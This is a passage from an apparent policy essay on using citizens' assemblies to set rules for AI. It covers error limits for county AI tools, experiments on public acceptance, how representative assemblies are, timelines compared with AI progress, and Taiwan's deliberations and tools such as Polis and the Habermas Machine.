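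The proposed error limit was to apply to every AI system the county uses, but a single limit would not suit both Microsoft's office assistant and the cameras that read car number plates. Classifying the systems would solve this problem. If a bad email draft is four times as harmful as a good one is useful, the limit for the office assistant should be 25%. If wrongly flagging a car as stolen is 50 times as harmful as a correct reading is useful, the limit for the cameras should be 2%. An assembly could choose these ratios for a few classes of system, and the board could then place each tool in a class and have it audited.

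This arrangement would give the board a good deal of power. It could relax the cameras' limit more than twelvefold by moving them from the strict class to the lenient one, without changing the assembly's numbers. The county employees on the board might well be colleagues of the people who bought the cameras. The board should therefore publish its reasons for each classification, and a later assembly should be able to review any classification that residents dispute.

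The two methods compete in some cases. Moralez came to the assembly hoping to end the county's use of AI. If a majority had agreed with her, the council would have had to choose between a ban and a system of risk classes that assumes the county will use AI in some form. The methods also compete when a regulator and an assembly want different limits for the same tool, because only one limit can apply.

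### Where an assembly could fit into a risk-based law

Both the EU's AI Act and NIST's voluntary American framework leave judgements of value to somebody. An assembly could make or review several of them:

| Judgement | Work for specialists | Question for an assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a use belongs on the EU's high-risk list | Measure the harm it has done, and to whom | Is that harm serious enough, given the benefits? |
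| Whether a listed system is exempt because it poses no significant risk | Check what the system really does | Which examples in the official guidelines count as "significant"? |
| Whether an emergency-call tool's remaining risk is acceptable | Measure each kind of error for each group of callers | What is the highest acceptable rate for each? |
| When a general-purpose model should face extra duties | Find out which measurements predict dangerous abilities | How much evidence of danger is enough? |
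| How much risk an organisation should tolerate under NIST's framework | Estimate what each level would cost | Which level should it choose? |

The last option would be the easiest to try. NIST's framework leaves the risk tolerance open, so an American county that follows it could ask an assembly to set one without waiting for a new law. In Europe, a public ambulance service could hold its emergency-call tool to stricter error limits than the maker does by writing an assembly's limits into the contract.

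General-purpose models are the hardest case. Randomly selected citizens have no useful opinion on whether the EU has set its computing threshold correctly, but they could say whether a developer should have to prove a model is safe or a regulator should have to prove it is dangerous. Specialists could then look for a measurement that fits the citizens' answer.

A majority of an assembly could accept a tool that works badly for a small group not represented there. The law should therefore set a maximum error rate for any group of callers, which the assembly could lower but not raise.

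A regulator who wants to depart from an assembly's number should also have to say which part of the reasoning behind it she disputes. Suppose members chose 5% and she prefers 10%. She may have better figures on how much time the tool saves, in which case she should usually prevail. But if she disagrees because she thinks an error is less serious than the members do, she has no special expertise in judging that.

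## Whether citizens' assemblies make AI policy more legitimate

Almost no one affected by an assembly's advice took part in writing it. The 29 members of Snohomish County's assembly spent about 40 hours considering evidence and arguments, while a resident who calls 911 may know only that the county has rules on AI. Researchers have tested whether an assembly's involvement makes non-members more willing to accept a decision. Their experiments concern perceived legitimacy, not normative legitimacy.

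### What people think of decisions they dislike

People who get the policy they wanted usually think the process was fair, regardless of how the government decided. Researchers therefore focus on whether people whose preferred option lost still accept the result as legitimate, which is called losers' consent.

In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) gave 1,309 Irish citizens a fictional story about a universal basic income of €200 a week. Participants first said whether they supported the idea, then read a version of the story that always ended with the decision they opposed. In some versions, parliament decided alone. In others, parliament either followed or overruled a citizens' assembly's recommendation. Further versions replaced parliament's vote with a referendum.

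When the final decision followed the assembly's advice, people who disliked the outcome rated the process 0.96 points fairer on a scale from 0 to 10 than when there was no assembly, and their willingness to accept the decision rose by 0.58 points. A referendum helped more, adding about 1.5 points for fairness and 1.2 for acceptance. A government that mainly wants people who dislike its AI rules to accept them might do better to hold a referendum.

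Other studies mostly agree that involving citizens helps legitimacy. *Process vs. Outcome?* (Werner and Marien, 2022) found, across twelve experiments with 5,352 participants in the Netherlands and Sweden, that people judged participatory processes fairer than decisions by representatives alone. *Perception of the Legitimacy of Citizens' Assemblies in Deeply Divided Places* found public support in Northern Ireland for assembly decisions, even among people who disagreed with them, though less among those with strong ideological views.

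Some of this goodwill may depend on people hoping that an assembly will agree with them. In a survey of 15 Western European countries, Pilet et al. (2023) found that people's support for assemblies changed with the outcome they expected. Someone who wants strict rules for AI may like the idea of an assembly until one recommends lenient rules.

Assembly members can also accept a decision they opposed. The National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* summarises *Losers' Consent in a Deliberative Assembly* (2025), a study of about 100 people who took part in an assembly in June 2023. But these participants had heard the other side's reasons and had a chance to answer them, so their reaction is weak evidence of how the rest of the public would respond.

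### When the government ignores the advice

Holding an assembly and then rejecting its advice may do more harm than not holding one. In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) asked 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, to read invented newspaper articles about how to spend €10 million on transport. In three versions, 50 randomly selected citizens recommended two measures, and the Flemish government adopted both, one or neither. In the other versions, the government decided without an assembly.

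The table puts the Irish and Flemish results on a common scale from 0 to 100. Each figure is the change compared with a decision made without an assembly.

| Experiment | What happened to the advice | Perceived fairness | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Followed | +9.6 | +5.8 |
| Ireland | Overruled | +4.5 | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Flanders | Followed in full | +10.7 | +7.5 |
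| Flanders | Ignored | −10.7 | −8.8 |

The Flemish study also measured trust in the government, which fell by about 4 points on this scale when the government ignored the assembly. Following the assembly's advice in full raised trust in the government's transport decisions by about 3 points, but did not significantly raise general trust in the government. The 3-point gain disappeared when the comparison was with a government that had consulted experts and interest groups widely. The gains in fairness and acceptance stayed about the same in that comparison, so an assembly seems to improve both more than ordinary consultation does.

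The two studies' results agree when a government follows an assembly's advice but differ when it ignores that advice. One possible reason is that all the Irish participants first read that the question could go to an assembly, even those whose story then had none. Some in that group may have thought less of parliament for not using one, which would make even an overruled assembly look good by comparison. The Flemish comparison group read nothing about assemblies. The Irish study also tested only reactions to decisions that participants opposed, so whenever the final decision went against the assembly, the assembly had been on the participant's side.

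An older experiment by Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, which Van Dijk and Lefevere describe, suggests that ignoring people's advice can backfire because asking for it raises their expectations. One person divided $20 with another and always kept $17. Those left with $3 were less satisfied, and thought the divider less fair, if they had been allowed to speak beforehand.

Governments most often adopt only part of what an assembly recommends. In OECD figures covering 55 assemblies, about half had some of their recommendations implemented, four in ten had all of them and one in ten had none. In an experiment in Flanders, adopting one of an assembly's two measures left public support 2.5 to 5.3 points lower than having no assembly. Snohomish County's council could therefore adopt many of its assembly's 35 recommendations and still disappoint people. It may fare better than the government in the experiment,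 which gave no reasons, if it explains why it rejected the others, but the experiment did not test the effect of explanations.

All these effects depend on people hearing about the assembly. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, 2024) reports that only 13% of American respondents said they knew about such forums in general. If an assembly raises acceptance by 6 points among losers who hear of it, but only one in five of them does, the average rise among all losers is 1.2 points. For the same reason, a council that quietly shelves the report of a little-known assembly may lose hardly any public trust.

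### How far the results apply to AI

None of these experiments concerned rules for AI. Fewer people have an opinion about the error rate of an emergency-call tool than about taxes, welfare or buses. That may not matter much, because Germann and colleagues found that the effect of an assembly didn't depend on how strongly people felt about the issue or how important they thought it was. The effect was concentrated among people with little trust in politicians.

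Ireland is also unusual because about two-thirds of its voters had heard of the national assembly that met from 2016 to 2018, and some Irish assemblies had led to changes in the law. Americans who don't know about that record may see an assembly on AI as less legitimate.

A county could test this directly. It could ask residents whether they prefer a 5% or a 15% error limit, then tell each resident that the county had chosen the other. A random third would read that the council had set the limit, another third that an assembly had recommended it, and the rest that a panel of experts had recommended it. If answers varied about as much as they did in Ireland, the county would need around 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference.

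### An AI tool for losers' consent

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help make decisions acceptable to people who lose the vote. They recruited 181 Americans online to vote on a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic workers. Some participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. Some saw a map that placed interviewees by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support each proposal. Those who saw the map had to open the profiles of three people with different views, which included interview recordings, before moving on. Others did both or neither.

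The researchers then told everybody that the decision had gone against them. Among people who had not been interviewed, those who saw the map trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt they understood it better, by 0.77. They were also more willing to abide by it, by 0.34, though this result is less certain. The map did not measurably change their opinions of the policies.

The interview made people feel more heard but did not significantly raise their trust. It also weakened the map's effect from 0.71 standard deviations to about 0.18. The researchers suggest that the interview made participants more invested in the process, so losing annoyed them more. That would fit the Flemish result, although each of the four groups had fewer than 50 people.

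The experiment also shows that people can perceive a decision as legitimate when it lacks normative legitimacy. Participants came to trust collective decisions that were simulated, and the researchers chose which profiles to display so that the crowd appeared to disagree with each participant. A government could presumably use the same tool to build trust in the outcome of a rigged consultation.

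An assembly could use the recordings without the deception. Members who accepted a 15% error limit and members who wanted 5% could each record their reasons, so other residents would hear the arguments as well as the number. This would partly address Lafont's complaint that outsiders can't adopt a conclusion without knowing the reasons for it.

### Why an assembly can't replace a poll

Even a perfectly random group of 29 people is a poor guide to public opinion. If the population is evenly split, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), where *n* is the number of people in the group:

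| Group | Size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County's assembly | 29 | ±18 points |
| Belgium's panel on AI | 60 | ±13 points |
| The EU's panel on virtual worlds | 150 | ±8 points |
| A typical national poll | 1,000 | ±3 points |

If half the county is in favour, support in a random group of 29 could easily be anywhere between 32% and 68%. About 71% of such groups would differ from the county by more than five percentage points by chance.

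Real assemblies aren't perfectly random, because most people decline the invitation. Germann reports in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* that 3% of those invited to Belgium's G1000 agreed to attend, compared with 7% for an assembly in British Columbia and 8% for one in the Netherlands. Between 52% and 70% of the people then selected turned up.

Low acceptance rates are a problem mainly when the people who accept differ from those who decline. Suppose a county is evenly split between supporters and opponents of AI, and 4% of opponents accept the invitation but only 2% of supporters do. Two-thirds of the volunteers will be opponents, so a random draw of 29 volunteers will contain, on average, about 19 opponents and 10 supporters. Drawing 2,900 people from the same pool would nearly eliminate the random variation, but about two-thirds of the assembly would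 still be opponents.

If older people are more likely both to oppose AI and to volunteer, an age quota removes the resulting bias. But if opponents volunteer twice as readily as supporters within every age group, organisers will fill each age quota with two opponents for every supporter. The effects of leaving a trait out of the quotas were visible in the Lisbon assembly, which did not balance its members in this way. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that they more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education.

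A high voting threshold protects an assembly well against chance in the selection of members, but less well against a pool of volunteers that leans one way. Suppose that members vote as they would have done before the assembly. If the county is evenly split on a proposal, 29 residents chosen at random have about a one in 3,700 chance of producing the 24 votes that Snohomish County required. If the members are drawn from volunteers, two-thirds of whom favour the proposal, the chance rises to about one in 22. The assembly voted on more than 50 proposals, so a bias of that size could have caused one or two of them to pass.

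Defenders of assemblies can reply that good deliberation requires every important viewpoint to be represented, even if not in exact proportion to the population. That is reasonable when members are looking for problems or testing arguments, but the proportions matter once they vote.

The public also seems to care how closely an assembly mirrors the population. Germann told 1,308 Irish residents about an assembly whose advice parliament followed, leading to an outcome they opposed. A closely representative assembly raised both fairness and acceptance ratings by about 17 points on a 100-point scale. Over-representing people who disagreed with the respondent by five percentage points cut the gain to 8 points, and over-representing them by 20 eliminated it. Over-representing university graduates also reduced the gain, even among respondents who were graduates themselves.

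In an assembly of 29, five percentage points is only one or two seats, so almost any real assembly could fail this test. However, Germann gave every participant such figures, which outsiders seldom hear. Organisers who publish an assembly's make-up may lose some public acceptance, but people need that information to judge whether its claim to represent them is fair.

### Whom people see as representing them

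People outside a citizens' assembly are more likely to support it and its conclusions if they see its members as people like them, according to Van Dijk, Pow and Marien in *How minipublics can help democracy*. Organisers usually try to achieve this likeness by selecting members by age, gender, education and region. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether people in the UK judge likeness by the same traits.

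Researchers showed people pairs of imaginary assembly members and asked which would represent them better. Every profile listed gender, age group, type of area, ethnicity, disability, education and region. In the first survey, 1,151 people chose members for a general assembly and for an assembly on climate change. Profiles for the general assembly also gave the party each person supported, while those for the climate assembly gave the person's level of concern about climate change. In the second survey, 576 people chose members for a climate assembly from profiles that included both details.

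Shared politics mattered most in the general assembly, and shared concern about the climate mattered most when the profiles left out party. When profiles showed both, party came first and climate concern second, ahead of every demographic trait. Demographics still mattered, since a model that used party alone correctly predicted 63% of choices for the general assembly, compared with about 73% for one that used all the traits. Younger people seemed to care most about age, and women to care more than men about gender.

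The question may have biased answers towards shared opinions, since the researchers defined a good representative partly as somebody with the same concerns. They also asked about individual representatives, and a person who wants a like-minded representative may still want a balanced assembly. Respondents to the second survey could also make other suggestions, and the most common were about how members behave, such as whether they listen and keep an open mind.

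Kalayci and colleagues then used the first survey's respondents as a pool and simulated 250 panels of 40 people under each of several selection rules. They measured how far each panel's views on climate change departed from those of the whole pool. The last column converts their averages into the number of seats that would have to change hands to correct the difference:

| Selection rule | Average error | Seats out of 40 |
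|---|---|---|
| Simple random draw | 9.4% | 3.8 |
| Quotas for the seven demographic traits | 9.5% | 3.8 |
| Demographic quotas plus party | 9.1% | 3.6 |
| Demographic quotas plus party and climate concern | 3.5% | 1.4 |

In the simulation, demographic quotas did not improve the balance of opinion, and party quotas barely helped, although party and climate concern were moderately related. The simulation left out refusals, because the computer could pick anybody in the pool. It therefore doesn't show how well demographic quotas would correct for a pool in which opponents of AI had volunteered more often.

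Organisers of an assembly on AI could apply the lesson fairly cheaply by asking volunteers how they feel about AI, comparing the answers with a large poll of the county, and adding a quota for attitude. Snohomish County's quotas were all demographic, so they don't show whether its members began with typical views of AI. A rough attitude quota would correct more of any imbalance than having none, although some volunteers might misstate their views to improve their chances of a seat, and a single question won't capture someone who likes AI in hospitals but fears it in policing.

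### Whom people trust to make the rules

An assembly's legitimacy also depends on the alternatives. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that an AI company can build a safe and useful system and still have no recognised right to set the rules for it. Social media platforms gave billions of people new ways to speak, but the public still questioned why a few firms should decide what everybody sees. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but in Abiri's view it can't justify Meta having so much power over public debate.

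The same objection applies to an assembly that an AI company convenes to write rules for its own models. Abiri wants rules to come from institutions the public already recognises, to be written in terms people can follow, and to be open to independent challenge. An assembly called by an elected council does well on public recognition, but a council or court has to hear any challenges after the assembly disbands.

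In Meta's 2025 forum, fewer Americans supported company control than government control over the use of AI glasses in public places, so companies can't claim much of a mandate from it. But the question covered only one product and measured support for control rather than trust.

Goldberg and colleagues asked about 2,000 people each in the United States, Ireland and Finland how much they trusted different decision-makers in general. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 4.5 for citizens' assemblies and 4.4 for ordinary citizens, but 3.8 for government and parliament and 3.3 for politicians. Trust in politicians may be a poor guide to trust in an AI regulator, since people tend to place more trust in legal institutions and other bodies that check power. Trust in experts may also differ.

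People who trust assemblies more than politicians don't necessarily want assemblies to make the final decisions. When the same respondents chose between imaginary assemblies, they were 4.1 percentage points less likely to pick one that made binding decisions than one that advised elected officials. They were 5.7 points more likely to pick one in which citizens deliberated with politicians, civil servants and stakeholders than one made up of citizens alone. They also preferred 500 members to 20, and a 71% majority to a 52% one.

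Those preferences fit a system where an assembly advises on an error limit and a regulator sets and enforces it. They fit less well with Snohomish County's decision to keep its own staff away from the assembly, because people other than the organisers may see the assembly as cut off from the county rather than independent.

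## Whether deliberation is fast enough for AI

A citizens' assembly usually takes several months to produce advice, which is quick compared with making a law but much too slow for an emergency. The table compares four attempts to govern AI and lists the time to advice separately from the time to a binding rule.

| | Start | Advice | Binding rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | – | In force August 2024, after 3 years 3 months | High-risk duties due December 2027 and August 2028, after 6 years 7 months and 7 years 3 months |
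| Belgian panel on AI | December 2023 | April 2024, after nearly 5 months | None | None known |
| Snohomish County assembly | Council's vote, July 2025 | July 2026, after 12 months | None reported by December 2026 | None reported |
| US export-control order | Letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | – | Same day | Same day, lifted after 18 days |

These timelines don't all start at the same stage. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* dates the Belgian project from 1 December 2023, but the foreign ministry must have decided on it earlier. The European figure excludes the Commission's work before its proposal, and the American one excludes the time officials took to decide on the order.

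### Where the time goes

The EU's AI Act was by far the slowest of the four. In the Omnibus, lawmakers postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. That delay is longer than the time Snohomish County took to go from its council's vote to its assembly's report.

An assembly lengthens the process only if lawmakers wait for it. If the Commission had held a year-long assembly while governments negotiated the Act, the Act could still have come into force after 39 months. If lawmakers had waited for the assembly before they began negotiating, the Act would have taken 51 months. Belgium's panel met too late to influence the Act and did not delay it.

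Most of the time it takes to run an assembly passes before its members meet. Snohomish County's council voted in July 2025 to hold one, and the organisers planned to post invitations the following February, according to The Herald. Members started work in May and presented their report two months later, so preparation and recruitment took about ten of the twelve months. A county that kept trained staff and a pool of residents already drawn by lot could avoid much of this delay.

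The delay matters because officials keep using AI in the meantime. The Herald cites a survey in which about 45% of state and local governments reported using it. In Bellingham, Washington, at least one employee had prompted an AI tool to favor one company over another in its answers about a software contract. The winning company's $2.7 million contract cost $1 million more than the losing bid.

A government can reduce the harm from delay by stopping an activity before deliberating on it. Snohomish County did this when it paused data centre development. A pause is harder to justify for a tool that people already depend on.

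### The export-control order of June 2026

Governments can act on AI within hours if they already have the power. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer. It had launched Fable 5 publicly only three days earlier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026).

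Officials issued the order under existing export controls, so they didn't have to pass a law or consult anyone. Comparing the order with the AI Act is therefore partly a comparison between using a power and creating one. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, European authorities will also be able to order a dangerous system off the market without a new law.

The letter gave no details of the danger. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. Those safeguards keep users away from the powerful cybersecurity abilities of Mythos, the underlying model. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in saying so, replied that the technique worked in only one narrow case and could draw similar abilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Outsiders could not easily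 check either side's claims because the government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

Some people doubted that the order was about risk at all. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether officials were attacking Anthropic in particular or taking an extremely hawkish view of national security. He had grounds for suspicion, because in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts.

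The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). Without detailed public reasons, it is hard to tell whether the order gave everyone time to fix a real problem or was a mistake that cut off hundreds of millions of people.

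Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. An assembly could help design such a process, though it could not have examined the technique on a Friday evening.

### Which rules go out of date first

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives models tasks of known difficulty and estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, so after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6). The table applies that rate to the periods above, although the actual rate varied.

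| Period | Months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| US order in force | 0.6 | 1.1 times |
| Belgian project, start to finish | 7 | 3.8 times |
| Snohomish County, council's vote to report | 12 | 10 times |
| Postponement of the EU's duties for listed uses | 16 | 22 times |

The rate is fairly secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Changes of up to 10% either way imply that the time horizon grows roughly 8 to 13 times a year. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would mean growth of about 17 times a year.

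AI models' ability to complete longer tasks does not translate directly into greater risk. A tenfold increase in task length doesn't make an emergency-call tool ten times as dangerous. Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still do worse on work that needs judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

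Rapid progress is a serious problem for technical rules because they depend on what current systems can do. If developers learn to produce an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, it may fall below the AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. But this would not change the judgement behind the rule, that developers of very dangerous models should have extra duties.

The same is true of an error limit. If an assembly thinks one error is as bad as a ten-minute delay, it should accept errors in up to 5% of calls from a tool that saves 30 seconds a call, and up to 10% if a new version saves a minute. An auditor could calculate the new limit without the assembly meeting again, provided the assembly had recorded the ten-minute figure and not only the 5% limit.

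Belgium's panel provides some evidence that value judgements last. According to Missions Publiques, the panel's members wanted stricter rules than the AI Act's on deepfakes and on the part people should play in decisions made with AI. More than two years later, EU lawmakers also decided that the Act was too weak on one kind of deepfake and banned AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent. Nobody has shown that the panel influenced the lawmakers, but its concern was still relevant long after the models of early 2024 had gone out of date.

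Values can change too, as the fall in Americans' enthusiasm for AI between Meta's two forums suggests. New AI abilities also raise new questions. For example, an assembly that approved a tool for transcribing emergency calls would not have considered one that decides by itself which ambulance to send. Assemblies' judgements therefore need reviewing, though probably less often than the technical rules do.

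### Taiwan's online assembly of March 2024

Taiwan's government held a national deliberation in a single afternoon. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online to discuss how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", meaning roughly whether people can trust what they see online. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* describes how it worked:

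1. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers from its official 111 number and received 1,760 valid responses.
2. Organisers at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University selected participants to match the population by age, gender and region, and also recruited people who work in the digital industry.
3. Participants received briefing material that seven experts had reviewed, and answered a survey.
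4. They joined 44 groups on a discussion platform built at Stanford University. Software managed the speaking time and encouraged quieter members to talk.
5. Each group put its two most important questions to a panel of eight academics.
6. Participants answered the survey again.

The Taiwan deliberation was a deliberative poll, like Meta's forums, and produced no joint recommendations. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 436 people completed both surveys. Participants discussed whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them, and three ways platforms might use AI against false information (Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*).

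Recruiting by text message was quick, but fewer than one in a hundred people replied. Only 11.7% of participants had no college education. The organisers wanted a little over half of the group to be people who need a computer or the internet for work, but the final figure was 92.7%. Audrey Tang, digital minister at the time, has called the group "statistically the same as the wider polity" in a transcript on archive.tw. That was roughly true of age, gender and region, but not of education.

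Some opinions changed a good deal in one afternoon. Support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content fell by 27.5 percentage points to 55.6%, perhaps because participants heard about drawbacks they hadn't considered. The ministry reports no comparison group, so it is hard to be sure why. Participants answered about half a knowledge question more correctly, on average, than before.

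The survey also left an important conflict unresolved. After deliberating, 85.3% agreed that large platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must therefore have agreed with both statements, although two bodies can't both have primary responsibility. People drafting a joint recommendation would probably have noticed the conflict and had to debate it. Leaving out the drafting saves time, but it also removes this chance to work through the conflict.

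#### Did the assembly lead to a law?

Taiwan passed a law against fraud soon afterwards, and Tang presents the assembly as a response to scam adverts that used deepfakes. The dates fit:

| Event | Date | Days after the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet approves an anti-fraud package | 9 May 2024 | 47 |
| Legislature passes it | 12 July 2024 | 111 |
| The fraud act takes effect | 31 July 2024 | 130 |
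| The ministry defines which advertising platforms it covers | 16 September 2024 | 177 |

The cabinet's package required large advertising platforms to help identify, report and remove fraudulent content or risk heavy fines or suspension, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). Tseng and Yang's *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments* gives the date of the final vote, and *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms* (2024), from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, gives the last two dates. In September the ministry also named four foreign platforms that had to comply, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*.

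It is much less clear that the assembly caused any of this. None of the survey results the ministry published concerned scam adverts. In an interview on archive.tw (2025), Tang said participants wanted platforms to verify advertisers and pay for losses from unsigned adverts. They may have said so in their groups, but in its summary the ministry mentions neither proposal and says only that the findings correspond to a bill the cabinet had recently proposed. That bill also covered banks, phone companies and online games, so officials had probably begun much of the drafting before the assembly met.

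The closest match is a rule that adverts must disclose any deepfaked images of people. After the discussion, 89.7% of participants wanted platforms to make users label AI-generated content. But about 92% had wanted this beforehand, so ministers would have learned the same thing from an ordinary poll. The assembly probably added public support to a law that was already on its way. That is useful, but it is weaker evidence for deliberation than the dates suggest.

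Passing a rule quickly also doesn't mean anybody will use it. In May 2023, Taiwan's legislature created a procedure for removing political deepfakes before elections. A candidate asks the police to examine a recording, and if they confirm it is fake, platforms have two days to take it down on request. *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026) found that nobody had reported an election deepfake through the procedure in three years. Lin blames the safeguards that lawmakers added to protect free speech.

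### Faster ways to ask the public

Taiwan has also long used Polis, an open-source tool that maps opinions without a meeting. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to one another, which prevents most quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that every group tends to support.

To find these, Polis roughly multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 100 people fall into a group of 80 and a group of 20:

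| | Agreement in the large group | Agreement in the small group | Overall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| Statement B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

Statement A would win an ordinary vote, but Polis ranks B higher because both groups mostly accept it. This protects minorities better than a simple majority does, but only if the software identifies them as a group. It would probably count two deaf participants among 1,000 as part of a larger group.

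vTaiwan, a volunteer-run consultation process, has used Polis on several technology policies. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan*, list subjects from online alcohol sales to driverless vehicles. In a conversation that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published, Tang credited the process with half a dozen laws and regulations, including one on Uber. That is a better record than any assembly on AI has, although Tang is a long-standing supporter.

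#### The Habermas Machine

Polis finds statements that people already agree on, whereas the Habermas Machine writes new ones. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which Google DeepMind's researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question. One AI model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule uses the predicted rankings to choose a winner. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the models use the criticisms to write a revised one.

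The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members' views also tended to move closer together. Repeating the exercise with a sample chosen to represent the UK population produced similar results.

The preference is real but modest, since people chose the human's version 44% of the time. A statement can also please everybody by being vague, as with the Snohomish assembly's one unanimous proposal. A model that predicts what people will endorse may produce many more vague statements. To check for this, organisers could ask officials whether they could apply each statement as a rule, as well as asking participants whether they liked it.

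#### Public input that AI companies run

AI companies have used similar methods on a large scale. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution" and trained a model on it. According to Landemore, the model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of a model trained on the company's own principles.

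In one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users how they used AI and what they hoped to do with it. The interviews covered 159 countries and 70 languages. If a human interviewer can manage 40 conversations a week, the company would have needed about 2,000 of them. By the OECD's count, about 81,000 people in total had sat on an assembly in its member countries by 2023.

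Through its 2023 Democratic Inputs to AI programme, OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public views on how AI should behave. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

None of these projects gave the public lasting influence. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its models in January 2026, with advice from a few outside experts and from the model itself. Anthropic had no obligation to involve the public again, and speed was not the obstacle, since the company had shown more than two years earlier that it could do so.

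Faster tools would not have saved Snohomish County much time either. Even if AI had cut the two months between the assembly's first meeting and its report to a single day, the county would still have needed ten months to get started and would still be waiting for the council to act.

### What people lose by answering a machine

In Anthropic's Polis exercise, the average participant voted on 34 statements, about 3% of the total. Participants couldn't ask what a statement meant or explain why it would hurt them. Someone who thinks a 15% error rate is acceptable might change her mind when the man beside her says that dispatchers already misunderstand his mother's accent. A chatbot can describe that problem, but she doesn't have to justify her answer to someone in the room.

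Organisers can restore part of this. TIME reported that in the online forums Tang helped to launch in 2023, a chatbot prompted participants to engage with different arguments before they answered a survey. Unlike a poll, this gives people reasons to think about. But participants still don't have to persuade anyone, and the company or government running the chatbot chooses the arguments.

Hearing other people may also matter more than having a chance to speak. In an experiment by Fulay and colleagues, hearing from people with different views raised trust in the result among people on the losing side, but an interview with an AI system had no measurable effect on their trust. If that holds more widely, a company could learn a lot about its users from 81,000 interviews without making its decisions any more acceptable to them.

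Another difficulty is that when a model condenses thousands of answers, no participant has read them all or can vouch for the summary. By contrast, when assembly members write their own recommendations, a council can ask them what a passage means. Models also have their own biases. Organisers could publish the answers with names removed, have several companies' models summarise them separately, and ask a random group of participants to correct the drafts. Landemore includes a similar correction in her three-tier plan.

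AI seems more useful for supporting a discussion than for replacing one. Tang says language models in Taiwan summarised the groups' conversations as they happened, a task that once took students days. The participants still had to convince one another, because a proposal advanced only if its supporter won over the nine other people at the table.

### Dividing the work between assemblies and experts

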